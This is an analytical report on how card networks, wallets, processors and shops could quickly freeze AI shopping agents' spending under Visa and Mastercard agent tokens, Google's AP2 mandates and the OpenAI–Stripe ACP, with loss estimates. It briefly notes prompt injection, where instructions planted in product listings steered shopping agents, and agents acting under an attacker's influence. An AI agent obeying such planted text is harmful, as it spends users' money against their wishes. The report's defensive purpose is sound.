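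Once a rule blocking the provider's Token Requestor ID has spread through the network's systems, it applies from the next authorisation request. If spreading the rule took a minute, at most 600 purchases, worth $48,000, would get through. The rule would take effect just as fast for a provider with 200 million cards, while suspending those tokens one at a time would take more than two days.

Visa knows which customers have open purchase instructions, so the network could speed up the token-by-token method by suspending their tokens before the others. If only 100,000 of the 2 million have open instructions, the network could refuse new credentials to the provider and then suspend those 100,000 tokens in 100 seconds. Most of the remaining tokens would be idle, apart from those that shops charge for subscriptions. This approach needs no new rule at authorisation, but the network must be able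 to refuse credentials to one company.

The provider could suspend the tokens itself if it still controlled its systems. Mastercard says each request can suspend up to ten of its tokens, so suspending 2 million would take 200,000 requests. At 100 requests a second, that would take 33 minutes, the same as in the example. Switching off its own agents would be quicker, so the provider would suspend tokens mainly if it feared that someone had copied them.

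If the job were left to the banks, it would finish only when the slowest bank did. If the 2 million cards came from 500 banks, each bank would have 4,000 on average. Software that handled 10 cards a second would finish these in under seven minutes. But Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management* describes a manual routine, in which a customer reports a lost phone and a bank employee looks up the tokens and suspends the right one. At two minutes a card, 4,000 cards would take 133 hours of work. A bank with no software for the task would have to rely on a rule in its own authorisation system.

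Suspending tokens one at a time could also warn the intruder. Mastercard notifies the token requestor whenever a token's status changes. Someone in control of the provider's systems would see from these notices that a freeze had begun and could quickly spend with the remaining tokens. A rule on the requestor's ID might not trigger the notices, since it would leave each token's status unchanged. The intruder would still notice payments failing, but by then the rule would apply to all the provider's tokens.

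Ending the freeze raises similar problems. The network could remove a rule in one step, but resuming the tokens one at a time would take another 33 minutes. Whoever resumed them would also have to skip any token that somebody had suspended for another reason, such as a stolen phone. Mastercard's separate suspensions help when different parties suspended the same token, but a bank may have suspended some of the tokens itself before the emergency. The bank must choose a reason for each suspension from lost device, stolen device, fraud or "other", and a faulty agent would presumably count as "other". The bank can also add a comment of up to 500 characters, and using the same wording for every token in the freeze would help staff find them later.

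### How quickly a change takes effect

The one-minute delay in the example is a guess, and the networks' public statements give little basis for a better one. In PYMNTS, Visa's Rubail Birwadker stressed the importance of "instant revocation" for agent tokens but gave no time in seconds. Visa operates tens of billions of tokens, according to PYMNTS, so it has experience of changing them at scale. That experience is mostly with customers who replace cards or lose phones, and it may not include stopping millions of tokens at once.

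Companies that build on the networks give a few hints about speed. Enfuce's *Token lifecycle management via API*, a guide for card issuers, says that changes to a token appear in the customer's digital wallet "in real-time". A wallet update doesn't prove that the network has begun declining payments, though the two probably happen close together. OpenWay reported in 2021 that some banks found the newer Visa and Mastercard interfaces faster than the older messaging system, but it gave no measurements.

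The most concrete clue to how quickly a block takes effect comes from an unrelated task, moving a bank's customers from one type of Mastercard account to another. The bank sends two updates for the same tokens, and Mastercard has it wait three seconds between them. Mastercard does not explain the pause, but the reason may be that the first update normally finishes within that time. If so, a change to a token takes effect within seconds. This is weak evidence about a suspension and weaker still about a new rule on a company's ID, because the network might have to copy the rule to several data centres before it applied everywhere.

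Mastercard confirms each suspension to the bank, so a bank could measure the delay. It would suspend a test token, attempt a small purchase with it every second and record when the first one failed. Only the networks can run this test on a company-wide rule, and that result would matter more than the speed of a single suspension.

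## Signed spending mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Visa and Mastercard can stop an agent by changing an entry in their databases, but Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has no such database. The agent keeps its mandates as signed files, and a shop or wallet can verify the signature without checking with anyone whether the user has changed her mind. Although AP2 defines no way to cancel a mandate, a mandate doesn't move money by itself, so wallets, card networks and banks can still stop an agent by refusing to act on its mandate.

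### Five roles and two kinds of mandate

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core specification, divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the product, fills the basket and makes the purchase.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, holds the user's means of payment. It checks the agent's permission and then releases a payment token.
- The merchant checks that the agent may buy these particular goods.
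- The merchant payment processor checks that the token fits the purchase and takes the payment.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves what the agent may do.

The trusted surface must not use an AI language model. The other parties may use one, but ordinary code must do all the checking. These rules exist because AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. In published security tests that support this assumption, researchers steered shopping agents by planting instructions in product listings.

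A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means. It goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network.

Each mandate has an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has not yet chosen, and a closed mandate approves one specific purchase. A user who is present approves the closed mandates herself. If she plans to be away, she approves open mandates first, and the agent later signs the closed ones. Each open mandate contains the agent's public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can sign a closed mandate that passes the checks, so a thief who copied only the open mandate could not spend with it.

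Articles from 2025 describe Intent Mandates and Cart Mandates, which version 0.2 replaced. Intent Mandates roughly correspond to version 0.2's open mandates, and Cart Mandates to its closed Checkout Mandates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* analyses the older design and warns that mandates could be forged and that agents could act under an attacker's influence. Some of its findings may not apply to version 0.2, which was still current in late August 2026.

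### A $199 purchase while the user is away

The sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a pair of limited-edition gold trainers, women's size 9, for $199. Suppose the woman from the earlier examples wants them but will be busy when they go on sale. She tells her agent to buy one pair from a particular shop for up to $200. The agent repeats the task back to her, and she approves it on the trusted surface with a face scan or fingerprint.

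The agent now holds her two open mandates. The open Checkout Mandate lists the shoes, the quantity and the shop. The open Payment Mandate sets the $200 limit and names the same shop. It also contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate, a short code computed from the file, which would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The hash prevents the agent from pairing her $200 limit with permission to buy something else. Both mandates expire after one hour.

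When the shoes go on sale, the agent puts a pair in its basket. The shop signs the basket, committing to supply the shoes at $199. The agent then signs a closed Payment Mandate and a closed Checkout Mandate, each tied by hashes to the basket and to the matching open mandate. It sends the payment mandates to the credential provider and receives a token, which it gives to the shop with the checkout mandates. The shop passes the token to its processor, and a card payment then goes to the network and the bank as usual.

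| Order | Who checks | What must be right | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trusted surface | The user's identity and her consent to the limits | The face scan fails |
| 2 | Credential provider, and sometimes the network | The signatures, the agent's key, the price and the shop | The shoes cost $230 |
| 3 | Merchant | The signatures, the agent's key, the goods, and the basket it signed | The agent has ordered a different model |
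| 4 | Merchant payment processor | The token, the payment mandates, and their links to the basket and the open Checkout Mandate | The agent has attached the token to another basket |
| 5 | Network and issuer | The token, the account and the bank's own rules | The network has suspended the token |

In the sample data, the agent signs the closed Payment Mandate 13 seconds after the open mandates begin and the closed Checkout Mandate 6 seconds later. A person would have little chance of noticing and stopping a mistake in that time.

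The merchant's check partly solves the problem of the agent that has permission to buy shoes but buys an $80 kettle. The open Checkout Mandate identifies the acceptable product by its item number, so an honest merchant's software would detect the kettle. The credential provider would not detect it, because the Payment Mandate contains the price, the merchant and a hash of the basket but no description of the goods. This protects the user's privacy, but it means that only the merchant compares the goods with her instructions.

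Reuse is a more serious weakness. The $200 limit applies to each purchase, so a faulty agent could try to buy several pairs in separate baskets with the same open mandates. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing them until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. That rule depends on the agent's own software, which AP2 otherwise treats as untrusted. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A credential provider that wants to cap total spending at $200 should keep a record of the open mandates it has already accepted.

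### Cancelling a mandate before it expires

Suppose she changes her mind after ten minutes, before the shoes have gone on sale. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* recommends that the shopping agent give users a way to manage their active mandates. Version 0.2 does not cover managing them through an external trusted surface, such as a separate wallet or a bank's app. She would therefore probably have to cancel through the agent's own app, which may not help if the agent itself has gone wrong.

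If the app deletes the mandates, an honest agent will stop spending. But an intruder who had already copied the mandates and the agent's private key could keep using them until the hour ended.

The credential provider and the shop would not learn that she had cancelled. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a verifier (any party that checks a mandate) checks the chain of signatures, confirms that the closed mandate has kept the values in the open one, and tests the purchase against each limit. AP2's own steps do not include checking whether the user has withdrawn her permission.

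AP2 does leave room for such a check, because a mandate can carry any field from SD-JWT VC, a proposed internet standard for signed digital credentials. In *SD-JWT-based Verifiable Digital Credentials (SD-JWT VC)*, Terbu, Fett and Campbell (2026) define an optional "status" field that a verifier can use to look up whether a credential is still valid. A credential's holder can hide some fields for privacy but not this one, so an agent could not conceal it from a shop.

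It is less clear whether a verifier has to read the field, since AP2's verification steps do not mention it. For the signature chain, AP2 relies on *Delegate SD-JWT* (Oliver, 2026), a draft by a Google engineer, which in turn relies on the published SD-JWT standard. Any duty to check the status would have to come from these two documents or from a separate agreement, such as a card network's rules for its members. A freeze should not depend on such an indirect duty, and even a firm duty would not help with mandates that lack the field.

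Oliver acknowledges that a user has no easy way to tell every shop that she has cancelled a mandate, whereas a bank that issues credentials can publish a list of those it has cancelled. He suggests short expiry times and tight limits to reduce the problem. AP2 also recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task.

That advice works well for buying shoes that go on sale this afternoon. But two of AP2's other examples, waiting for a price to fall below $100 and buying concert tickets as soon as they become available, could each take weeks. For such tasks, even the shortest workable expiry may be far too long in an emergency.

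### Refusing a valid mandate

A valid signature is evidence that the user gave permission, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay. A credential provider must receive a valid Payment Mandate before it releases a token, but AP2 doesn't require it to release a token for every valid mandate. Any party can also challenge a purchase by asking the user to confirm it through her bank, and the issuer can decline the payment.

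This gives several parties a way to stop an agent before its mandates expire.

| Who acts | Action | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential provider | Withholds payment tokens | New purchases with the cards and accounts it holds | Tokens it has already released |
| Any verifier | Removes the agent provider from its trust list | Purchases under mandates which that provider signed, at that verifier | Mandates that rely on a credential from another issuer |
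| Network, credential provider or processor | Invalidates a token after its release | A purchase that the bank has not yet approved | Purchases that use new tokens |
| Issuer | Declines the authorisation request | Purchases with its own cards | Other banks' cards, and payments that involve no bank |

Withholding tokens is probably the best place to start, because the purchase fails before the shop or bank has to do anything. If the credential provider gets its tokens from a card network, the network could refuse to supply them, as Visa could refuse credentials in its own scheme. AP2 also allows the credential provider to send the money itself, for example by bank transfer, in which case it may be the last party able to refuse.

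Invalidating tokens is useful against an agent that already has one. AP2 expressly permits this only when an agent uses the same open mandate twice. A company that plans to invalidate tokens in an emergency should get clearer permission in its contracts.

These refusals are less dependable when one company plays several roles. AP2 allows a shopping agent to be its own credential provider, for instance by storing users' cards. An intruder who took over such a company would control both the agent and the party meant to check it. If the company also ran the trusted surface, the intruder could fake the user's approval too. For a card payment, the shop, the processor, the network and the issuer could still refuse. A planner should therefore find out which company plays each role.

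#### Removing an agent provider from the trust list

AP2 offers two ways to show that a user approved a mandate. In the Trusted Agent Provider model, the company that offers the agent runs the trusted surface and signs the mandate with its own key. Verifiers keep a list of the companies they trust to do this honestly. In the User Credential model, a bank or other issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the user's wallet signs the mandate with it.

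The Trusted Agent Provider model is well suited to stopping one company. After removing the company from its list, a verifier rejects every mandate the company has signed, including those signed weeks earlier. The woman could still buy shoes from the shop herself, but she could not buy them through the agent even if she approved the basket in person, because the company also signs that approval.

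Removing a company quickly is difficult because each verifier has its own trust list. Massar's *Agentic Protocol Fragility* describes these lists in the first version of AP2 as manually curated. If people still edit them by hand, a one-hour mandate might expire before a small shop removes the company. The lists of large wallets and processors matter much more, because each wallet or processor handles payments for many users or shops.

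A company that still controls its systems may be able to disable its own mandates. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which covers the use of AP2 with Google's Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, requires a company that signs for its users to publish at least one key in its profile. If a key were stolen, the company could presumably replace it with a new one. Shops would reject the old mandates once they had reloaded the profile, and users could approve new ones. An intruder who controlled the profile could also add a key of their own.

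The User Credential model is less convenient for a freeze because verifiers do not need to know the agent's company. They could refuse the agent's public key, but AP2 does not specify whether a company should use one key for all its agents or a separate key for each customer. With separate keys, verifiers might need a list of millions of keys. The issuer could instead cancel the user's credential, if verifiers check for cancellation, but the user would then lose every agent that relies on it. Waiting for the credential to expire would take too long, as the one in AP2's sample data lasts more than six years.

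#### Stopping only unattended purchases

AP2 also allows a more selective freeze. Purchases made while the user is away come with an open mandate, unlike those she approves in person, so a credential provider could refuse every purchase that relies on an open mandate and still serve people who approve each basket themselves. This would be a good first measure in most emergencies because it stops the agents that can repeat a mistake without anyone noticing.

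AP2 already has an error message that could be used for a freeze. When a merchant or credential provider returns "unresolved_constraint", the agent can bring the user back to approve the purchase. The message is meant for limits that a verifier does not understand or cannot check, so this use would stretch its definition. It would also be unsafe if an intruder controlled the trusted surface and could fake the approval.

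AP2 has no error message for a temporary refusal. Two of its four error messages are final, and an agent that received one would presumably give up on the mandate. The other two can send the purchase back to the user or to an ordinary checkout. A "try again later" message would be a small addition and would make a freeze easier to lift. Without it, credential providers would have to choose between losing mandates unnecessarily and bothering millions of users for approval.

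In other respects, withholding tokens is easy to reverse. It doesn't invalidate the mandates, so agents can use them as soon as the credential provider resumes issuing tokens. Users would have to approve new mandates only if the old ones had expired during the freeze. After a one-day freeze, every one-hour mandate would have expired.

### If expiry were the only stop

Suppose users stop signing new mandates when the emergency begins, but nobody refuses the existing ones. If users had been signing one-hour mandates at a steady rate, the time left on the existing mandates would be spread evenly between zero and 60 minutes. After *t* minutes, the share still valid would be 1 − *t*/60, so half would remain after 30 minutes.

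AP2 also gives an example of a mandate that an agent can use once a month, up to 12 times. Such a mandate lasts about a year, so its expiry would hardly limit the agent's spending during an emergency.

| Time since the last new mandate | One-hour mandates still valid | 12-month mandates still valid |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 75% | More than 99.9% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 0% | More than 99.9% |
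| 1 week | 0% | About 98% |
| 6 months | 0% | About 50% |

The agents of the hypothetical provider from the previous section together make 10 purchases a second at $80 each. If each agent uses its one-hour mandate once, at a random moment within the hour, 18,000 mandates remain unused when users stop signing. The agents use them over the next hour at a steadily falling rate and spend $1.44 million. A network rule that took effect within a minute would limit the loss to $48,000, about a thirtieth as much.

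This calculation assumes that the agents keep to their usual pace, which makes expiry look more effective than it would be against an intruder, who would have good reason to hurry. If each of the 18,000 mandates had a limit of $100, the intruder could use them all in the first few minutes and spend up to $1.8 million before most had expired. Expiry limits the total loss, provided that nobody can reuse a mandate, but it does little to slow a fast agent.

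Mandates would not cap spending if an intruder had the provider's signing key, because the intruder could sign new open mandates with any limit and expiry date, in the name of any user whose payment details the agent could reach. AP2 requires the provider to keep this key away from the agent, so a confused or manipulated agent should not be able to do this. Someone who had broken into the provider's servers might, and verifiers would then need to remove the provider from their trust lists.

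Monthly mandates pose a different problem because they remain valid for months. A mandate with a limit of $200 per purchase and 12 monthly uses could authorise $2,400 in total. AP2 also lets the user set an overall budget, and a $1,000 budget would stop the agent after five purchases of $200. The monthly interval also limits spending, since an agent that bought something yesterday should have to wait until next month to buy again.

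Suppose the provider's customers held 2 million monthly mandates, with purchases spread evenly over the month. About 67,000 would fall due each day, and at $80 each the agents could spend $5.3 million a day for months. Customers would want many of these purchases, such as pet food or contact lenses. But if a fault made the agents buy the wrong items, waiting for the mandates to expire would be far too slow.

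The verifier can enforce the budget and the interval only by tracking earlier uses of the mandate and the total spent, which AP2 requires it to do. If an agent could take the same mandate to a second credential provider, that provider might start its count from zero. The user can prevent this by limiting the mandate to a particular card or account, and trusted surfaces should set that limit by default for repeat purchases.

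### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance's work

The FIDO Alliance is now developing AP2, and its working groups could add a cancellation check to the next version. AP2 lists two groups that will take part, one for agentic authentication and one for payments. Representatives of Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, and those two companies are also the best placed to carry out the check.

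Mastercard has also brought Verifiable Intent to the Alliance. This specification, which it developed with Google, defines a signed record that links a purchase to what the user approved. It appears to be the standard record that Fourez and Haymond mentioned. A bank could use the record to refuse a purchase that doesn't match the user's approval. If an agent's purchases do match, a bank or network could stop them only if it had another reason to refuse them or learned that the user had withdrawn her approval.

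The most developed proposal for faster cancellation is the status list, a separate internet draft that Terbu and colleagues cite as a way to use the "status" field. The organisation that issues the credentials publishes a signed file in which each credential has a numbered position. A verifier downloads the file and checks the credential's position. With two bits per credential, the file can show whether each one is valid, cancelled or suspended, which is the distinction a freeze needs. A list for 2 million mandates would take about 500 kilobytes before compression, so size should not be an obstacle.

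At least one other project, OID4Pay, includes such a list in its design. Its *SD-JWT VC mandate* describes a payment mandate that points to a status list and gives the mandate's position in it. The project is little known, so this is evidence that the idea fits the format, but not that anyone uses it at scale.

A status list takes effect only as fast as verifiers download new copies. If each verifier fetched the list every five minutes, at times spread evenly, half would have the new version after two and a half minutes and all after five. This is much slower than a rule at the network but far faster than waiting an hour. Verifiers would also need to agree on what to do when the list is unavailable. If they accepted mandates anyway, an attacker could defeat the freeze by taking the list offline, but if they rejected them, a technical failure could stop every agent's purchases.

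Oliver's concern about individual users largely disappears if the agent's provider publishes a list for all its customers. But a provider that has lost control of its systems cannot be relied on to suspend its own agents. A list run by a card network, a bank or a large wallet would be safer, and the provider could still be allowed to add entries.

The FIDO groups could make the check compulsory through an existing AP2 feature. Anyone can define a new type of limit for a mandate, and a verifier must treat a purchase as failing any limit it does not recognise. A limit such as "valid only if this list shows no suspension" would therefore force every verifier to check the list or refuse the purchase. No such limit exists yet, and shops with older software would refuse mandates that included it. Those refusals would be acceptable for monthly mandates, which carry the most risk, while one-hour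 mandates could omit the limit at first.

The signature rules are not yet settled. Internet drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them, and the version of Oliver's draft that AP2 relies on was due to expire on 23 October 2026. This is a good time to ask for a cancellation rule, because the rules can still change and companies have less old software to replace than they will once millions of agents use the protocol.

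## Single-use payment tokens in the OpenAI–Stripe protocol

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) avoids the problem of mandates that stay valid for months. Each purchase gets its own payment token, which works at one shop, up to a set amount, for a limited time. Few tokens are waiting to be used at any moment, so a freeze has little to cancel. But the customer's card stays on file, and the agent's company can use it to create new tokens, so a freeze has to stop the company from creating them.

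OpenAI built the protocol for Instant Checkout, whose original version it withdrew in March 2026. The design still matters because Stripe uses the same tokens with other AI agents.

### Buying the shoes in ChatGPT

Suppose the woman from the earlier examples buys her $80 running shoes inside ChatGPT, from a shop that supports ACP. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* covers the order and OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* covers the payment:

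1. ChatGPT sends the shop the item and her address. The shop returns the full basket with tax and delivery, which comes to $80.
2. She reviews the order and presses "Buy".
3. OpenAI sends her card details to the shop's processor, along with an "allowance" that limits the payment.
4. The processor returns a token that stands for those details and limits.
5. OpenAI passes the token to the shop and asks it to complete the order.
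6. The shop accepts or declines. If it accepts, it charges the card through its processor, and an authorisation request goes to the network and her bank as usual.

The allowance must name the shop, the checkout session, the currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. OpenAI bases the maximum on what the buyer has chosen, so the processor should refuse any higher charge.

OpenAI signs the request to the processor, but the request contains nothing the woman signed. The processor has to trust OpenAI that she pressed "Buy", and an intruder who controlled OpenAI's systems could request tokens for purchases nobody had approved. AP2 has the same weakness when an agent's company signs mandates for its users. Later versions of ACP may have reduced this weakness, since *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, by Stripe's Sadanani, lists buyer authentication among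 the additions.

### What the token fixes and what the shop sees

Stripe's Shared Payment Token was the first token to follow this specification. The agent's company keeps the customer's card in its own Stripe account and uses a secret key to create each token from that card. According to Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*, the company must supply seller details, a currency and a maximum amount. Stripe makes an expiry time optional, although OpenAI's specification requires one. Stripe's sample token expires after 24 hours.

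"Single-use" is slightly imprecise, because Stripe treats a token as used up when charges reach its maximum amount. A shop that charged $80 on a $100 token might therefore be able to charge another $20. OpenAI largely avoids this by setting the maximum to match the basket total.

The shop usually doesn't see the full card number or the security code. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* lists what it does see, including the card's brand, last four digits and expiry date, the customer's name, and a profile that identifies the agent. However, a large merchant that stores card details in its own secure vault receives them itself if it connects directly to OpenAI.

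The agent's company can also let a shop save the card for later purchases. Stripe lists only one option for this, which is for purchases made with the customer present at the checkout, so a saved card shouldn't let an unattended agent keep spending.

### Revoking a token

The company that created a token can revoke it. Stripe's *Shared Payment Issued Token* gives the command as `POST /v1/shared_payment/issued_tokens/:id/revoke`, which revokes one token at a time. The shop then sees that "the issuer" has revoked the token, by which Stripe means the agent's company, not the customer's bank.

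Shops have no equivalent command for live tokens. Stripe's *Class GrantedTokenService*, a reference for Java programmers, describes a revoke command for shops that works only on test tokens. But a shop can leave a token unused.

Revoking a token stops a payment that the shop has not yet confirmed. A shop collects money through a PaymentIntent, Stripe's record of a payment, and has to confirm it before the charge goes ahead. It can't do this with a revoked token. Stripe doesn't describe revocation as reversing a charge that the shop has already confirmed. To undo that charge, the shop would have to cancel the order or refund the customer.

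The time available to revoke a token is probably very short. In Stripe's *Testing*, the sample code creates and confirms the payment in a single request, and OpenAI expects a completed order in reply when it hands over the token. Most shops would therefore charge within seconds. Revocation is more useful against a shop that holds tokens for hours before charging them.

A shop can also use a Shared Payment Token to take payment through a processor other than Stripe. Stripe then forwards a usable credential made from the original card. After that, revoking the token may be too late, and someone would have to stop the payment at the other processor, the network or the bank.

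OpenAI's specification has a command to create a token but none to revoke one, so revoking a token issued by a processor other than Stripe would depend on what that processor offers. OpenAI can separately ask the shop to cancel a checkout session, which requires a working connection to the shop but does not involve the processor.

### Who can refuse a purchase

| Who refuses | Action | What it stops | What it misses |
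|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stops requesting tokens | New ACP purchases through ChatGPT | Tokens that shops already hold |
| Stripe or another processor | Refuses OpenAI's requests for tokens | New purchases at shops that rely on it for tokens | Shops that use another processor's tokens |
| Stripe or another processor | Refuses to charge tokens it has issued | Purchases the shop has not yet charged | Payments already moved to another processor |
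| Merchant | Declines orders from ChatGPT | Purchases at its own shop | Every other shop |
| Issuer | Declines the authorisation request | Purchases with its own cards, if it can recognise them | Other banks' cards |

OpenAI can stop agent spending most simply and completely, as long as it controls its own systems. If it has lost control, the payment processor is in the next best position to do so. Every token request includes OpenAI's API key, a secret code that identifies the sender, so a processor could reject all of OpenAI's requests without affecting people who shop on the merchants' own websites.

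Stripe should block only the creation of Shared Payment Tokens and leave the rest of the account working. When Stripe announced the protocol, it noted that OpenAI also used Stripe to bill ChatGPT subscribers. If token creation and subscription billing run through one account, disabling the account would stop both.

A processor could freeze spending temporarily by returning the specification's "service_unavailable" reply, which can include a time for OpenAI to try again. OpenAI defines this reply for outages and maintenance, so a freeze would fall outside its stated purpose, but the software should already be able to handle it. AP2 has no such message. A processor could also return "rate_limit_exceeded" to slow purchases while it investigated a suspected fault.

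#### Merchants' right to decline an agent

According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol project's website, businesses can accept or decline purchases based on the agent, the transaction or their own rules. A shop should identify ChatGPT by the API key and signature on each request. The request also contains the name "ChatGPT", but any software could send that name.

This lets each shop refuse a single company's agents, but stopping the company everywhere would require every shop to act. Stripe hosts the ACP connection for shops that use its Agentic Commerce Suite, so it could presumably close those connections to one agent in a single step. Shops that run their own connections would still have to act themselves.

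Some merchants already refuse agents on their ordinary websites. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. These examples show that large merchants will turn agents away without being ordered to. Because they are standing commercial policies, they don't show how quickly a shop could impose a block in an emergency.

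### Few live tokens, but millions of stored cards

The number of unused tokens depends on how many the agent's company creates each second and how long shops take to charge them. Take the hypothetical provider from the earlier sections, whose agents make 10 purchases a second at $80 each. If shops charge each token 30 seconds after its creation, on average, 300 tokens are live at any moment:

10 tokens per second × 30 seconds = 300 tokens

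The 300 tokens are worth $24,000 in total. With one-hour mandates, the same provider had 18,000 unused permissions when users stopped signing, worth 60 times as much, or $1.44 million. The provider could revoke all 300 tokens in three seconds at 100 a second, while suspending 2 million network tokens took 33 minutes even at about 1,000 a second.

These figures depend on shops charging quickly. If shops waited the full 24 hours before expiry in Stripe's sample, 864,000 tokens would be live, worth about $69 million. Shorter expiry times would reduce that total without inconveniencing most customers, because shops rarely need a day to charge for goods such as shoes.

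A thief who copied the live tokens would gain little, since each works only for the seller named in it. The stored cards are much more valuable. If the provider keeps 2 million cards on file and an intruder takes over its systems, the intruder could create an $80 token from every card and spend $160 million. Revoking the first 300 tokens would barely reduce that loss. The provider has to be blocked from creating more, and the processor can do that even if the provider has lost control of its systems.

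Customers can remove their own cards, but this is far too slow for a large emergency. ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers can delete a card in their account settings. When Instant Checkout launched, subscribers could pay with the card already on file, so someone who had added a card only for her subscription might not have realized her agent could use it.

### What the payment network sees

Visa and Mastercard receive whatever card credential the processor sends for authorisation, but not the Shared Payment Token's limits, which stay with Stripe. OpenAI's *Key concepts* says that "eligible cards will be upgraded using network tokenization". Under OpenAI's payment specification, network tokens are preferred, but full card numbers are also accepted. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* says that the company intends to move entirely to network tokens as they become supported, while still serving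 ineligible cards.

What the network can learn from a network token depends on who requested it.

| Credential in the authorisation request | What the network can probably tell |
|---|---|
| Full card number | Nothing that separates the purchase from one a person made |
| Ordinary network token, requested by OpenAI | That the token belongs to OpenAI |
| Ordinary network token, requested by the processor | Which processor requested it, but not whether an agent paid |
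| Network token made for agents | That an agent paid |

OpenAI does not specify which company requests the tokens. If OpenAI requests them under a Token Requestor ID that it uses only for agents, a network could block that ID and stop only these purchases. If Stripe requests them under an ID that also covers saved cards, the network would face the same difficulty as with Fiserv's tokens. The woman's bank may have even less information for identifying the purchase as an agent's, since her statement shows the shop's name, as if she had bought the shoes directly from its website.

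Stripe has since made these payments easier to recognise. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports that Stripe is extending Shared Payment Tokens to include Visa's and Mastercard's agent tokens, and already uses them for purchases through some AI agents. Either network could then refuse a payment using its own scheme's controls. Stripe is also adding Affirm and Klarna, which let customers pay later. A purchase through either lender might not produce a request on the customer's own card, so it would be better to stop it at Stripe.

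### Instant Checkout since 2025

Instant Checkout no longer operates as it did at launch, when OpenAI promised that more than a million Shopify merchants would join the first Etsy sellers. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch* cites Shopify's president as saying that only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools by 3 March 2026. Quartz (2026) partly attributes the low uptake to a 4 per cent fee on each sale. Walmart found that shoppers were three times less likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT than after following a link to its website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

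Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates the removal of Instant Checkout to 4 March 2026, and Quartz calls the product discontinued. OpenAI was less definite. A spokesperson quoted by The Keyword described Instant Checkout as "transitioning to apps". Later that month, OpenAI wrote that it was giving the feature lower priority as a standalone product, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026).

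The payment design may remain in use in apps that merchants build inside ChatGPT. *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift*, an article from Checkout.com, describes two arrangements that replaced Instant Checkout. Either ChatGPT sends the shopper to the merchant's own site, or the merchant builds an app inside ChatGPT and takes delegated payments. Walmart's app uses Walmart's own payment system, so such apps need not use OpenAI's tokens. OpenAI was still publishing the checkout and payment specifications in July 2026, but its guide for new merchants began with product listings.

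Stripe and OpenAI still develop the protocol, and its open-source licence lets anyone use the code. Stripe appears to do much of the practical work. Sadanani counts four releases in roughly the first six months, and the project's site directs interested AI companies to a Stripe address. In August 2026, the site named ChatGPT as the first AI platform to adopt ACP and listed no others.

PayPal is the best-documented processor other than Stripe. It announced in October 2025 that it would adopt ACP, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Capital Brief reports that PayPal planned to process card payments for Instant Checkout from 2026, but OpenAI withdrew the feature in March, so PayPal may have processed few, if any.

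Stripe's tokens are used beyond ACP. Stripe's commerce suite also supports Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, and Sadanani names Etsy, Coach, Kate Spade and Ashley Furniture among the suite's customers. A freeze by Stripe could therefore block spending by agents that don't use ACP. The freeze would need a separate rule to cover the stablecoin payments that Stripe is testing, in which one program pays another for data or services without a checkout.

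ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's current payment product, also uses a separate token for each purchase, according to Anews' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026). The card networks issue these tokens, so they could refuse to issue new ones no matter which processor the shop used.

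## How much agent spending the networks can recognise

To refuse agents' payments and let people's payments through, a bank, network or shop has to be able to tell them apart. The card networks can recognise ChatGPT Wallet payments because they issue the wallet's tokens themselves. For other payments, the bank, network or shop has to rely on an agent indicator, which is data in the payment message or web request showing that an AI agent initiated it. The indicator helps a freeze only if it reaches a party that can refuse the payment. If a shop learns that its visitor is an agent but doesn't pass this on, the customer's bank can't use that information to refuse the payment.

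### What an agent signs and what the shop checks

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops distinguish approved shopping agents from other automated visitors. It builds on Web Bot Auth, the standard for signed web requests that Mastercard also uses. The agent's company signs the agent's requests with a private key and registers the matching public key with Visa, which publishes it in a directory so that anyone can check the signature.

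Suppose the woman from the earlier examples sends a registered agent to buy her $80 running shoes. When the agent opens a page on the shop's website, it signs the site's address and the page's location. It adds the number of its key, a start and expiry time, a single-use random value, and a tag. Visa has one tag for browsing and another for paying, so a shop could let agents look at its products but not buy them. VentureBeat reports that the agent also sends information on whether the customer already has an account with the shop, and can include payment data.

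The shop can check the signature itself or leave this to the company that delivers its web pages. Cloudflare, which does this for many websites, worked with both networks on their designs. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, list Cloudflare's seven checks:

1. Confirm that the request contains a signature and a description of what it covers.
2. Read the key's number and find the public key, either in Cloudflare's own stored copies or in the network's directory.
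3. Confirm that the signature has started and has not expired.
4. Confirm that the random value is new, so that a thief cannot copy a request and send it again.
5. Read the tag to see whether the agent is browsing or paying.
6. Rebuild the text that the agent should have signed.
7. Use the public key to test the signature against that text.

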